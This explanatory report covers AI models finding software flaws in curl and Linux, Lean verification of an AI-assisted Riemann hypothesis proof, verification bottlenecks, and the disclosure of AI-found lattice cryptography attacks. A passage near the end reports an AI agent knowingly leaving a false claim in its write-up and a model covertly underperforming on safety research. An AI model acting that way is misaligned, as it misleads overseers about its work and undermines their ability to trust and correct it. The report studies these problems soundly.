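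It was reasonable to expect the scan to find few flaws, because curl's developers have tested and reviewed the code for decades and earlier AI tools had already led to between 200 and 300 fixes. But people using AI models kept finding flaws after Mythos had gone through the code, so the scan did not show that curl was nearly free of them. In late May, Stenberg expected the year's total of published vulnerabilities to pass 30 by the end of June. By November, the team had confirmed 81, and every report it had received in the last few months had involved AI. Newer models and the number of people looking probably help to explain the later findings.

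In November, curl received results from a second Anthropic service. Stenberg compares them with the team's own verdicts in *curl on OSS-Scanner*. He doesn't know which model the service uses.

| | Mythos scan, May | OSS-Scanner, November |
|---|---|---|
| Reported as vulnerabilities | 5 | 45 |
| Confirmed, all of low severity | 1 | 5 |
| Ordinary bugs | 1 | 36 |
| Not bugs, or simply wrong | 3 | 4 |

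The later scan was much better at finding faults in the code, and 41 of its 45 reports identified real problems, but it was no better at identifying which of them endangered anyone. The team had become stricter about what counts as a low-severity vulnerability, which lowers the November figure somewhat. But Stenberg complains about a whole class of reports in which a model combines options in a way no user would and labels the result a security flaw. He adds that human reporters are also bad at distinguishing such bugs from security flaws.

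Anthropic's own figures look much better. Its contractors checked 198 of Mythos Preview's reports and agreed with the model's severity rating exactly in 89% of cases and to within one level in 98%. At those rates, the human check hardly changes the rating, so the model comes close to replacing people at this step. The two results may differ because Anthropic sent its contractors the findings that looked most severe, whereas curl's reports fall near the border between a weak vulnerability and an ordinary bug. curl's maintainers also know what their documentation promises and how people use the program. In May, three of the five "vulnerabilities" were limitations that the documentation already described.

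Other reports suggest that models are still generally weak at rating vulnerabilities. ISRG says they commonly get severity or exploitability wrong, even when the bug is real. They can also underrate a flaw. One Claude agent missed a flaw in the web software Vinyl Cache, and another found it but dismissed it as a crash the server could recover from. PentesterLab reports that further investigation produced a way to use the flaw to capture other users' requests and passwords.

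How well a model can check its own findings depends on the type of flaw. A standard tool detects memory errors when a program runs, and Carlini and colleagues report that all 112 Firefox bugs checked this way were real. No such tool exists for most logic errors. Joseph Thacker and a partner spent five months building an agent to find flaws in websites, and about 80% of its raw findings were false. A second agent, used only to disprove the findings, reduced the false share to about 60%. Models can do some of this checking well, though. While testing the compression library zlib, GPT-5.5-Cyber correctly concluded that a crash it had caused was unlikely to happen in real use.

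### Repairing the flaws

curl now gets more than one security report a day, twice as many as in 2025. In the spring, Stenberg was spending nearly all his working time on them. For each one, somebody has to verify the claim, judge its importance, write a patch, work out when the bug first appeared, and explain the problem to users. The Linux kernel's security list went from two or three reports a week to between five and ten a day, as Willy Tarreau (2026), in *Significant raise of reports*, wrote in March. Most of them were correct, and the list had to bring in more maintainers. Different people had also begun to report the same bug, which had never happened before.

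Maintainers used to complain mainly about bad reports, which they could close quickly. Stenberg says those have practically disappeared since the spring. Correct reports take longer to handle, and he doesn't think a project can ignore them just because a machine found the flaw.

Models can write patches, but not reliably enough to work alone. Patching is the clearest case in software security of a person and a model doing better together than the model alone. In 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities*, models received carefully checked advice about the flaw and how to fix it, but only 31% of their patches fixed the flaw without breaking something else. With wrong advice about the cause or the fix, the share was 15%, so the quality of a person's advice can make a large difference. At curl, a few of the patches that came with the scanner's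 November reports were almost right, but people more often had to write the fix themselves. One report had the problem backwards, and its patch would have created the vulnerability it described.

Flaws can go unrepaired for a long time. In April, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential flaws that Mythos Preview had found. The maintainers' speed was only part of the reason, because the search was only about a month old and Anthropic was holding reports back until its contractors had checked them. At curl, 11 of the bugs from the November scan were still unfixed when Stenberg wrote about them.

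Once a patch is published, attackers can also study it to learn what the flaw was and try to exploit it before users install the update. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) calls this period the "patch gap". Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview turned newly disclosed flaws in Firefox and Windows into exploits in hours, where people had needed weeks. Attackers were using the WordPress flaw less than two days after the patch came out. Large browsers update themselves, but Ptacek points out that to update some equipment in banks and hospitals, somebody has to drive to the building and press a button.

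Since October 26, curl has handled all but its most serious flaws in public from the first report. Stenberg admits this gives attackers more time to exploit them before a fix reaches users. He accepts the risk because the maintainers were close to exhaustion and strangers can now help assess the reports and write the patches. He also hopes they will catch incomplete fixes before release, since each time curl announces a fix, people use AI models to look for similar mistakes in nearby code.

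## Who checks a model's result, and how long does it take?

A curl maintainer can often check a bug report by running the demonstration that comes with it. Many research results have no such test, so somebody has to read the argument. In Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'*, Terence Tao says that bad mathematicians used to reveal themselves by writing badly and emphasising the wrong things. He says AI has made that signal unreliable, because its proofs look convincing whether or not they are correct.

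The amount of human checking depends mostly on how much of the result a computer can test. Three results from 2026 cover the range:

| Result | What a computer can confirm | What a person must still check | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack that runs (HAWK-256) | The program recovers the key | The test is fair and the target is the right scheme | A few hours |
| Proof in Lean (Riemann hypothesis) | Every step follows from the axioms | The formal statement means what people think it means | About a day |
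| Cost estimate (seven-round AES) | Separate parts, and a small version of the whole | The parts fit together and the way of counting work is reasonable | Nearly a month |

The times are only roughly comparable. The month for AES includes learning the subject and writing the paper, and the Riemann proof took a day to check only because it was already written in a form computers can process.

### Attacks that run

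A researcher can test a key recovery attack on a randomly chosen key without understanding the mathematics behind it. For this reason, Anthropic is much more confident in its attack on LEA than in the one on AES.

A person still has to check that the test gives the program no access to the secret and that the software it attacks implements the scheme faithfully. Most of the full-strength breaks in CryptanalysisBench ran successfully but exploited coding errors, so they revealed nothing about the designs.

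A successful run also confirms an attack only for the cases it covers. Nobody can run the HAWK attack on the two versions that HAWK's designers proposed for use, so a specialist has to read a proof and estimates to judge how much computation it would need. In July, Anthropic had not yet worked out exactly how many plaintext pairs the LEA attack needs, how much harder some keys are to recover, or how the attack extends to 14 rounds.

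### Proofs checked in Lean

About a hundred years ago, David Hilbert defined a proof as a list of formal statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. Mathematicians adopted the definition, but Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, knows of nobody who has tried to submit an article written strictly in Hilbert's system. Mathematicians write for each other and leave out steps that a trained reader can fill in, and occasionally a step turns out to be wrong. After Andrew Wiles presented his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993, a reviewer found a significant flaw, which took Wiles another year to fix.

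Lean is a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. A small program called the kernel tests each step against the rules of logic. Proofs in Lean usually build on Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems that mathematicians have written in Lean.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge released on November 20 has about 17 million lines of Lean, and Pagel notes that no human has read them. But the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof a day later. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), dozens of people recompiled the code without finding an error. MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland published a log of his checks. He compiled all 175,187 files, then ran checkers that other programmers had built separately from Lean's kernel. Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* reports that one of them, nanoda, took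 about 28 minutes to check the whole proof, and another, con-leche, took just over three. A third checker reached a limit on computing steps in five files, which passed once Sutherland raised the limit. *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) adds that a few checks were still running on November 22, but the completed ones had found no mistakes.

Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* gives two reasons to trust one program's verdict on another program's work. Lean's checker applies strict rules, whereas a language model works statistically, so the two are unlikely to make the same mistakes. Programmers have also written versions of the kernel in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) mentions two further precautions. Con-leche and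 another checker, con-ron, come with formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect proof. The checkers also worked from an inert copy, in case the original files contained malicious code.

Those precautions have a practical purpose. In September, the security company Trail of Bits published a "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem, a few lines long, that Lean displayed as correct. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) explains that the proof relied on a Lean function that cuts a piece out of a string of text. For a piece starting at an extremely large position, the function's logical definition gave an empty string, but the compiled version returned the whole string. Someone could therefore prove that a string was both empty and not empty, and any statement follows from a contradiction.

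The kernel was not at fault. The false proof relied on permission to trust compiled code, which Lean lists as an extra axiom when a user asks what a theorem depends on. So a person checking a Lean proof has to read the list of axioms as well as look for an error message. The Riemann proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms.

### Does the formal statement say what was meant?

A checker can confirm that 17 million lines prove a certain formal statement, but not that the statement is the Riemann hypothesis. For example, suppose somebody defined the zeta function by its best-known formula, the sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + …, and considered only the values of s for which the sum converges. The function has no zeros there, so the statement "every zero lies on the line" would be trivially true, and Lean would correctly accept a very short proof of it.

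Reading the statement takes far less time than reading the proof, but the reader has to know the mathematics and trace each definition to its source. Loeffler and Stoll had already done this work for the Riemann hypothesis. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes how they developed the theory of the zeta function for Mathlib and wrote a formal statement of the hypothesis. Sutherland and others then only had to confirm that Alpöge's theorem matched the existing definition exactly. Sutherland also tested whether the result could be used to prove other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis, which is a good way to expose a faulty definition.

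Reading the statement also shows which cases a result covers. News reports said that Alpöge and Claude had proved the generalised Riemann hypothesis. The formal version covers Dirichlet L-functions, the functions most closely related to the zeta function, but not the wider classes of functions for which mathematicians expect a similar result to hold.

A new definition is riskier than a well-known one because there may be no independent version to compare it with. This can happen when a model invents a concept, states a theorem about it and proves the theorem in Lean. Matthew Green writes on his blog, Cryptography Engineering, that the same is true of most new attacks in cryptography. He says formal proofs of attacks are very sensitive to the phrasing of the theorem, and judging that phrasing often takes a human expert.

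The certificate also does not show why the hypothesis is true. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on November 22. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance by mathematicians. The rules date from a time when acceptance was the only test available, but they also give people time to understand the argument.

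### An attack that nobody can run

The attack on seven-round AES takes at least 2^89 encryptions, so no one can try it on a real key. Nasr and Carlini instead had to establish separately that the right key produces a match in the attacker's table, that wrong keys almost never do, and that the total work is as low as the model had calculated.

They could settle the first point with algebra, which is fairly easy to audit. The second was harder. They produced a Lean proof that the attack rejects wrong keys with high probability, and checked the property exhaustively on small instances. They also took one random AES key and tried all 4.3 billion values of four key bytes that the attacker has to guess. Only the correct guess matched the 12-byte fingerprint, and every wrong guess differed in at least seven bytes. They then computed fingerprints for three billion random lists, looking for hidden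 relationships between the bytes that would cause extra false matches. They found none among the first seven bytes and extrapolated to all twelve.

These tests examine the parts of the attack, but an attack can fail even when all its parts work. Nasr and Carlini ran the whole attack on a miniature version of AES with a 24-bit key. Building the table took 77 minutes on 32 processor cores. The attack then recovered all eight random keys they tried, each in less than two and a half minutes. About 4.60% of lookups produced a match, compared with a predicted 4.59%. Trying every 24-bit key would have been much easier, so the miniature attack is useful only as a test. They also ran the attack on full-size AES with seven rounds, but let the attacker cheat in two places to make the computation feasible.

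Nasr and Carlini still had to decide how to count the work, because no standard rule converts other operations, such as storing results in a table, into encryptions. They treat 160 table lookups as one encryption, the rate used for the 2013 attack, and get totals between 2^89.3 and 2^91.4, depending on which optimisations they include. A Lean proof of the total would still need a definition of what counts as an operation, and a person would have to decide whether that definition is fair.

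Claude took about a week to discover the attack, and two researchers then took nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. Anthropic estimates that they spent several hundred hours learning enough cryptography to judge the claims and preparing the paper. For HAWK, by contrast, the 60 hours of work included verification, because the researchers could check the result just by running the final program.

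The checking took a month partly because the people doing it had to learn background that a specialist in AES would have learned faster. But Anthropic's researchers report that verification had taken up the vast majority of their time for months, and that they were reaching the limits of their knowledge. Nasr and Carlini write that a division of labour in which people mainly verify a model's output "feels uncomfortable".

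### How checking limits the gain in speed

Green concludes from the two attacks that "verifiability is now the bottleneck". He argues that models are good at producing real results but much better at producing misleading ones that look real. He finds that this often makes human attention more necessary than before.

A short calculation shows how tight the bottleneck is. Suppose people need D weeks to discover a result and V weeks to check it, so that the project takes D + V weeks. A model then makes discovery s times faster, while checking takes as long as before. The project now takes D/s + V weeks, and the gain in speed is:

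(D + V) / (D/s + V)

As s grows, D/s approaches zero, so the gain cannot exceed (D + V)/V. This is Amdahl's law again, with checking as the step that does not get faster.

If discovery takes 52 weeks (D = 52), checking takes four (V = 4), and a model makes discovery 52 times faster (s = 52), then discovery falls from a year to a week and the whole project from 56 weeks to five, which is about 11 times faster. However large s is, the project can't become more than 14 times faster, because checking still takes four weeks. The week of discovery and the month of checking resemble the AES project, but the year is invented for illustration, since nobody knows how long people would have taken to find the Möbius Bridge.

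Once discovery is this fast, speeding it up further hardly helps. Doubling the model's speed would raise the overall gain from 11 to about 12, while halving the checking time would raise it to almost 19. A result such as an attack that can be run might take only a day to check, and then the same 52-fold speedup in discovery would make the whole project about 46 times faster. The practical value of a faster model therefore depends heavily on what kind of result it produces.

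The formula uses the same checking time, V, whether a human or a model finds the attack, which favors the model. People who spend a year finding an attack learn the subject along the way and can probably check their own result quickly. Nasr and Carlini had to learn the subject after the model found the attack. If checking takes one week after a human discovery but four after a model's, the gain in the example drops slightly, to 53/5, or 10.6.

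A model can also keep working while people check its earlier results. If it finds a result every week and people need four weeks to check each one, the backlog grows by three results every four weeks. If every result is correct, the rate of confirmed results rises 14-fold, from one every 56 weeks to one every four, which is the same ceiling as before. The gain falls to sevenfold if half the results are wrong and a wrong one takes as long to reject as a right one takes to confirm.

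### Can models do the checking?

V need not be human time, which is the best reply to Green. In mathematics, models already do much of the work of making a proof checkable. In 2024, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London began a project to translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, with funding for five years. In August 2026, Claude completed the translation in 11 days. Anthropic reports that Claude worked largely autonomously and wrote 13 million lines, including some 29,500 intermediate theorems. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* gives Buzzard's view that this reveals a great deal about what formalisation can now do, but nothing about mathematics, since the theorem was already known.

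Translation into Lean still isn't automatic or instant. Computational Complexity (2026) reports that when Tristan Buckmaster released three results on fluid equations in September, he held back a fourth because its Lean verification had not finished. Just under half of the hundreds of mathematical results OpenAI has released this year came with Lean proofs, according to Pagel, and somebody has to read the arguments for the rest.

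Models can also catch human errors where no formal proof exists. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics from experts, on topics from fluid flow to black holes. A world expert without AI could solve a typical one in about a day or less, but experts in neighbouring specialties would need considerably longer. Most contributors changed the setting of a calculation they had already published, for instance by moving it from five dimensions to four, so solvers had to find the original work, understand it and adapt it correctly. A program graded the final answers, which were mostly numbers that nobody could guess.

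Five AI agents attempted the problems without human hints, once with web search and once without:

| Model | Solved with web search | Solved without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM-5.3 | 21 | 26 |

With web search, GPT-6 Astra cost less than $3 per problem on average. Its score was initially lower because several of its answers differed from the experts' solutions. When Chandra and colleagues went back to the experts, they found subtle errors in the original solutions, and every corrected solution matched the model's answer.

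*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) describes the same pattern on a larger scale. An audit of 202 text-only physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test written by experts, examined 98 on which graders had rejected a model's answer. It attributed the rejection to an error in the question or its reference answer in 86 cases, to the grader in four and to the model in eight. So when a strong model and an expert's answer key disagree about a calculation, it is now reasonable to suspect the key first.

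Checking only the cases where two answers differ is efficient, but it misses errors that both sides share. Chandra and colleagues re-examined problems that the model had apparently got wrong, so they could have missed a mistake shared by the expert and the model. The graders also looked at final answers, and a correct number can come from a faulty derivation. Without web search, GPT-6 Astra rejected two solvable problems as impossible, which would be a serious mistake for a referee to make.

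Large projects now normally use one copy of a model to referee another's argument, as the zeta function work and Liu and colleagues' search for attacks did. This catches many errors, but copies of one model may miss the same ones, and Claude itself sought a human check of the zeta function result. While two mathematicians checked it, Claude and another Anthropic employee prepared a Lean version.

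A model may also check a result poorly when it could do better. The agent that first had the idea behind the AES attack noticed a false claim in its own write-up and left it in. Tao warns that a model with a goal will "cheat like crazy" to reach it. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that GPT-6 Astra had underperformed on some safety research without saying so.

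A Lean check is stronger evidence than a second model's approval because it doesn't depend on a model's effort or honesty, and people can run it themselves. Green's bottleneck has therefore eased considerably since July for theorems with a well-understood statement. It remains for results like the AES attack, where people must judge an estimate of the computation required as well as a proof. Fluri and colleagues' proposal to express security games in a proof language would help, but only once cryptographers agree on how to count that computation.

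### More papers than reviewers can handle

Even if each result took no longer to check than before, reviewers would be struggling with the number of papers. arXiv is the server where physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post papers before a journal has reviewed them. Volunteer experts look at each submission to see whether it is suitable, but they don't check whether it is right. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, gives the number of papers that arrived each September:

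| September | Submissions |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 9,869 |
| 2024 | 20,569 |
| 2026 | 40,363 |

Submissions to arXiv took eight years to double and then doubled again in two. The latest batch generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators. Before AI, one person could in practice produce only so many independent papers, and moderators restricted the few authors who went far beyond that. On October 1, arXiv capped new submissions at two per author per month in every subject. Boboris calls the cap a stopgap while arXiv improves its tools and works out what good practice should be.

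The cap slows the flow of papers without making any of them easier to check. It also applies equally to a theorem with a complete Lean proof and to a paper its authors have barely read. A limit based on how much checking each paper needs would make better use of reviewers' time, though somebody would first have to assess how much that is.

Anthropic expects academic cryptography to develop the same problem as software security, where models find flaws faster than maintainers can handle them. An applied cryptographer who replied to Green worries more about good papers than bad ones, because conferences could soon receive far more of them than anyone can read. With some guidance, a model can already combine two known protocols, prove the combination secure and write the code. Such papers used to be worth publishing because the details are hard to get right. The cryptographer would like machine-checkable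 proofs to become the default, and doubts that researchers will have more time for hard problems if they spend it reviewing papers.

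## Who decides what a result means and what to do about it?

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, the field to which HAWK belongs. An unreleased Claude model found the results, and AI models wrote Lean versions of the proofs, according to Exame's *Claude descobre como atacar (em teoria) a criptografia do futuro* (2026). Anyone can therefore check the theorems by computer. But people who run browsers, banks and messaging services wanted to know whether the theorems put their systems at risk, which a Lean check can't show. People also had to decide whom to tell before publication and what to advise users afterwards.

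### An attack that wins only at enormous sizes

The most important paper concerns the mathematics behind two standards that NIST published in 2024. ML-KEM lets two parties agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA produces digital signatures. Both are post-quantum, meaning they are designed to resist quantum computers, which could break RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography if anyone built one large enough. Most web servers and browsers already support ML-KEM (Ryan, 2026, *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, Trail of Bits), and Signal and iMessage use it too.

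Both standards rely on a problem called Module-LWE, short for "learning with errors". The attacker sees a set of linear equations whose answers each contain a small error, and has to recover the unknowns. Writing out the equations takes a large table of numbers. To save space, the standards build the table from square blocks in which the first row determines all the others. Each row shifts the previous one to the right, and the number that falls off the end returns at the front with its sign changed. A block of size four would look like this:

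(a, b, c, d)
(−d, a, b, c)
(−c, −d, a, b)
(−b, −c, −d, a)

In ML-KEM and ML-DSA, each block has 256 rows, so 256 numbers determine all 65,536 entries. Lattices with this kind of pattern are called "structured". The most practical attacks ignore the pattern and treat the lattice like any other, but Anthropic's algorithm exploits it.

The number of steps the new algorithm takes depends on the size of the blocks, n, and on the rank, k, which measures how many blocks the scheme uses. For a fixed rank, it takes n^(O(log n)) steps on a quantum computer, according to *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) by the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 cryptographers. The O stands for a constant that the formula leaves out. This growth is called quasi-polynomial, and it is eventually far slower than exponential growth.

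The missing constant matters a great deal in practice. Suppose an older attack takes 2^(n/4) operations and the new one takes n^(100 log₂ n), which is the same as 2^(100 × (log₂ n)²). Both formulas are invented for illustration:

| Block size n | Older attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2^64 | 2^6,400 |
| 65,536 | 2^16,384 | 2^25,600 |
| 131,072 | 2^32,768 | 2^28,900 |
| 1,048,576 | 2^262,144 | 2^40,000 |

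In this example, the new attack is impractical at the size the standards use and outperforms the older one only when blocks are hundreds of times larger. If the constant were 1 instead of 100, the new attack would already match the older one at n = 256. The theorem's statement would be the same in both cases, so a correct proof of it can't establish whether ML-KEM is safe.

The way the standards get stronger also doesn't favour the new attack, because they raise the rank k and keep n at 256. With the rank included, the attack's running time is n^(poly(k) · log n), where poly(k) is a polynomial in k. If that polynomial were k², doubling the rank would multiply the exponent by four.

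CIRG calls the attack's scale "galactic". Even 2^1000 quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of the two standards. The best earlier attacks are also far from feasible, but they need vastly less computation. Anthropic found no better attack using ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice scheme, and no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices. Anthropic's other three papers strengthen the case for unstructured lattices, which need larger keys.

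### From the theorem to the danger

Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing theorist at the University of Texas at Austin, assessed the main result after seeing only the paper's title. In *Now It Can Be Told*, Aaronson (2026) concluded that cryptographers could no longer consider Module-LWE hard for quantum computers. He wrote that some of the main forms of post-quantum cryptography were therefore not really post-quantum. He also explained why current encryption was in no imminent danger, but pointed out that researchers very often improve an algorithm's constants.

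Once he could read the paper, he added an important qualification, which Tsai (2026) quotes in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*. The computation required is also exponential in a polynomial of the rank, so the effect on real encryption might depend strongly on whether anybody can improve that part. The title mentioned "small rank" but gave no way to tell how much the restriction mattered, and without that detail even an expert could misjudge the result.

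CIRG had more information, because Anthropic had given drafts to several of its members two weeks earlier. The group used AI models to help improve the attack and estimate its cost. This is direct evidence that models can contribute to a judgement about impact, but it was not a demanding test. Even if the models had overestimated the cost by a factor of a trillion, the attack would need about 2^960 operations instead of 2^1000, which is still far more than anyone could perform.

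Models have a mixed record of judging the impact of software flaws. Anthropic's contractors mostly agreed with Mythos Preview's severity ratings, while curl's maintainers rejected most of the scanner's ratings. Judging an attack on ML-KEM requires knowing how people use the mathematics, but a model can read the block size and rank in a public standard.

It is harder to judge how far the attack will improve. CIRG expects improvements in the near future but considers it an open question whether they will reduce the computation needed to break the real standards. Anthropic says the result lowers its long-term confidence in structured lattices. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* reports Ryan's view that such findings are hard to verify because the machines they target don't exist. Specialists' recent predictions about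 mathematics give little reason to assume that they are better than models at this kind of forecast, though they may be.

A better reason to have people assess the danger was that users needed to hear the verdict from somebody other than the company that had made the discovery. Anthropic said it had tested the attack and found that it could not threaten widely used systems, but a second Claude model could not have confirmed this independently of the company. The 21 cryptographers put their names and reputations behind the verdict. In that respect, the decision was reserved for people, even though models helped with the calculation.

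### Two weeks of private notice

Anthropic shared the drafts with several future members of CIRG on November 16. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) reports that other researchers learned of the finding after the "Lattice Frontier" workshop at MIT in mid-November. Anthropic also gave drafts to the US government.

The secret lasted about ten days. According to Knodel's *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (2026), *Nature* published a story on November 26 speculating about a devastating cryptographic breakthrough. The next day, Aaronson wrote that a major theoretical advance was coming but would not endanger deployed systems. On November 29, CIRG launched a website that named its members and promised a statement. Steve Weis, a security engineer at Anthropic, linked to it on X, and many readers took the link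 as a sign that something terrible had happened. Weis replied that the group was independent of Anthropic and that his post was not an announcement, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026).

The paper's title leaked on Monday. Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency executive among those briefed, posted a cryptographic hash of the title, which he could later use to prove that he had known it. Nobody can work backwards from a hash to the text, but anyone can guess a title and check whether its hash matches. Michael DeBono did this with Gemini and Claude Fable, which produced plausible titles until one matched. Anthropic published the papers that night, and CIRG released its statement the same day.

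Several people criticised how Anthropic had handled the release. The applied cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi, who had received an early copy, asked why the company had allowed an "uncontrolled fear cycle". The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) reports that he also asked why it had fallen to "random folks like me" to reassure cryptocurrency users. Aaronson did not understand why Anthropic hadn't released the paper once rumours began, since it posed no imminent threat. Other experts told CNN that the lack of information had caused undue panic online and in boardrooms.

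Knodel argues that the coordination worked as intended and that outsiders mistook it for evidence of a catastrophe. She says responsible communication can mean waiting, and that commentators should have been more patient. CIRG also welcomed this kind of research by AI companies, with responsible disclosure. Vinod Vaikuntanathan of MIT, a member of the group, told NPR that people should encourage attempts to break cryptography with the best available models, because surviving such attempts is what makes cryptography trustworthy.

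The two weeks of review seem to have been worthwhile. When the papers appeared, readers could also see an independent estimate of the resources the attack needs. Without it, many would have made the same inference from the title that Aaronson did. The silence of the last few days is harder to defend. Before publication, Kobeissi said he didn't think the result affected Bitcoin or Ethereum, without revealing how the attack worked. Anthropic could have given a similar assurance about deployed systems.

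But if a company gives such assurances about every harmless finding as soon as rumours start, people will take its silence as a sign that a finding is harmful. This became a practical concern two days after the papers came out, when US agencies revealed that AI companies had privately disclosed other discoveries.

None of the public accounts describes a model choosing whom to tell or when to publish. Anthropic made these decisions because it held the results and would have to answer for the consequences of releasing them. The people involved had shown no special skill at making such decisions, given how quickly the news leaked.

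### HAWK had designers but no users

The disclosure of the HAWK attack went more smoothly. Anthropic told the designers in June. Before the release, it also consulted academics about whether the findings were valid and sent advance copies to US government and industry partners. In late July it released the attack and coordinated a simultaneous notice to NIST's public mailing list. The designers withdrew HAWK from NIST's competition the next day.

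They could have tried to save HAWK, but CyberScoop reports that its keys would have had to double in size to keep the same level of security. Anthropic said this would remove much of what made the scheme appealing. Since signature schemes compete partly on size, they would have had to justify a larger HAWK against rivals that did not need the repair.

A model could have worked out the new key size and perhaps compared a larger HAWK with its rivals. But the designers had entered the scheme in the competition, so it was up to them whether to withdraw it. They had at least four weeks to think before the public heard anything, so their quick withdrawal doesn't show that they made the decision overnight.

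The risk and the responsibility were much simpler with HAWK than with ML-KEM. Nobody had deployed HAWK, so users had nothing to replace and attackers had nothing to gain from an early leak. The attack also ran on the small version, so there was little room to dispute that it worked. ML-KEM, however, is in browsers and messaging apps around the world. NIST controls the standard, but each company decides when to change its own software, so private notice to one team could not have prepared all of them.

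### Different advice from the same mathematics

For people already using the lattice standards, Ryan's advice on December 1 was to do nothing for the moment. He thought they were more likely to expose data by rushing to change keys or algorithms and making a mistake. CIRG recommended continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography, because older systems such as RSA would fall to a far smaller quantum computer than the new attack needs. It also suggested:

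- choosing the highest security level that each application can support;
- combining schemes that rest on different mathematics, so that an attacker has to break both;
- designing systems so that operators can replace one scheme quickly.

Justin Drake, who works on the Ethereum blockchain, went further and invited other blockchain projects to skip lattice signatures and use hash-based ones. Aaronson had wondered since 2022 why NIST preferred structured lattices when it could have used a less structured problem by accepting larger keys. CIRG now wants NIST to standardise more varied designs, even if they are less efficient.

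These people agree about the theorem and differ mainly over how much speed and storage to give up to guard against an attack that nobody has found. A model can estimate the extra time and storage needed, but how much risk is acceptable depends on whose data is at stake and who pays to protect it. That is a good reason for users and standards bodies to make the decision themselves, even if a model advises them well.

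The advice became more urgent on December 2, when the National Security Agency (NSA), the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House's cyber office announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. They saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA separately told operators of classified and military networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography at once. Eight technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, endorsed the guidance.

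A US official later told *The Wall Street Journal* that this warning concerned a different discovery, not the lattice papers, although many readers had connected the two. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, wrote that the push followed Anthropic's disclosures. But Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, note that the NSA's guidance leaves the lattice standards unchanged and directs operators towards them, which would be a strange response to news that those standards had become weaker.

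The agencies haven't named the affected algorithms. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, collects what others have inferred or heard, though none of it establishes what the companies found. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, suspects an attack by ordinary computers on 256-bit elliptic curves, based on which algorithms the NSA wanted operators to remove. Bruce Schneier reported hearing from a reliable source that one such curve, P-256, was "broken", but warned that cryptographers use the word differently from most people. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thinks people are reading too much into the advisories.

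In a short statement on December 3, NIST said it remained confident in its post-quantum standards, urged organisations to accelerate their plans aggressively, and promised an earlier timetable for retiring older algorithms. It gave no technical details. Soghoian worries that frightened organisations will now rush a change that needs planning and testing, and that important systems will fail as a result.

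It may well be right to withhold an attack that works on real systems while operators replace those systems. But outside experts then can't judge the danger, with or without an AI model, and have to trust the few people who have seen the evidence. Soghoian points out that the US government has a process for deciding whether to reveal software flaws it discovers. He thinks the process favours secrecy and doubts that it even covers attacks on the mathematics of encryption. He wants people from outside the intelligence agencies to take part in such decisions.

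Hours before the lattice papers appeared, two members of Congress asked for a classified briefing with Anthropic, OpenAI and several agencies, according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*. CIRG has asked AI companies to report which systems they attacked without success and how much effort they spent on each, which is information the public could also use.

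## Do the measurements show a faster research cycle or a replaced researcher?

Most of the evidence so far comes from single projects, and companies tend to announce the successful ones. In autumn 2026, figures also came out on everyday research at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, where people and agents design, train and test new AI models. OpenAI's figures include failures, so they are a better guide to how often this way of working succeeds. But almost all the available measurements lack a comparison that matters for judging whether the researcher was needed.

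### A test with three groups

Suppose a laboratory randomly splits 300 research tasks into three equal groups. Researchers working alone solve 40 of their 100 tasks, researchers with a model solve 70, and the model alone solves 75. A study of only the first two groups would report that the model raised the researchers' success rate by 30 percentage points. The third group shows that the researchers slightly lowered the model's success rate.

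The averages can also hide tasks on which researchers help. Researchers might have helped solve 10 tasks that the model would have failed and caused failures on 15 that it would have solved, reducing the number solved from 75 to 70. A laboratory that could identify those 10 tasks in advance, and involve a researcher only on them, would solve 85. Expertise can therefore still be useful when the average result looks like replacement, as long as somebody can tell which tasks need it.

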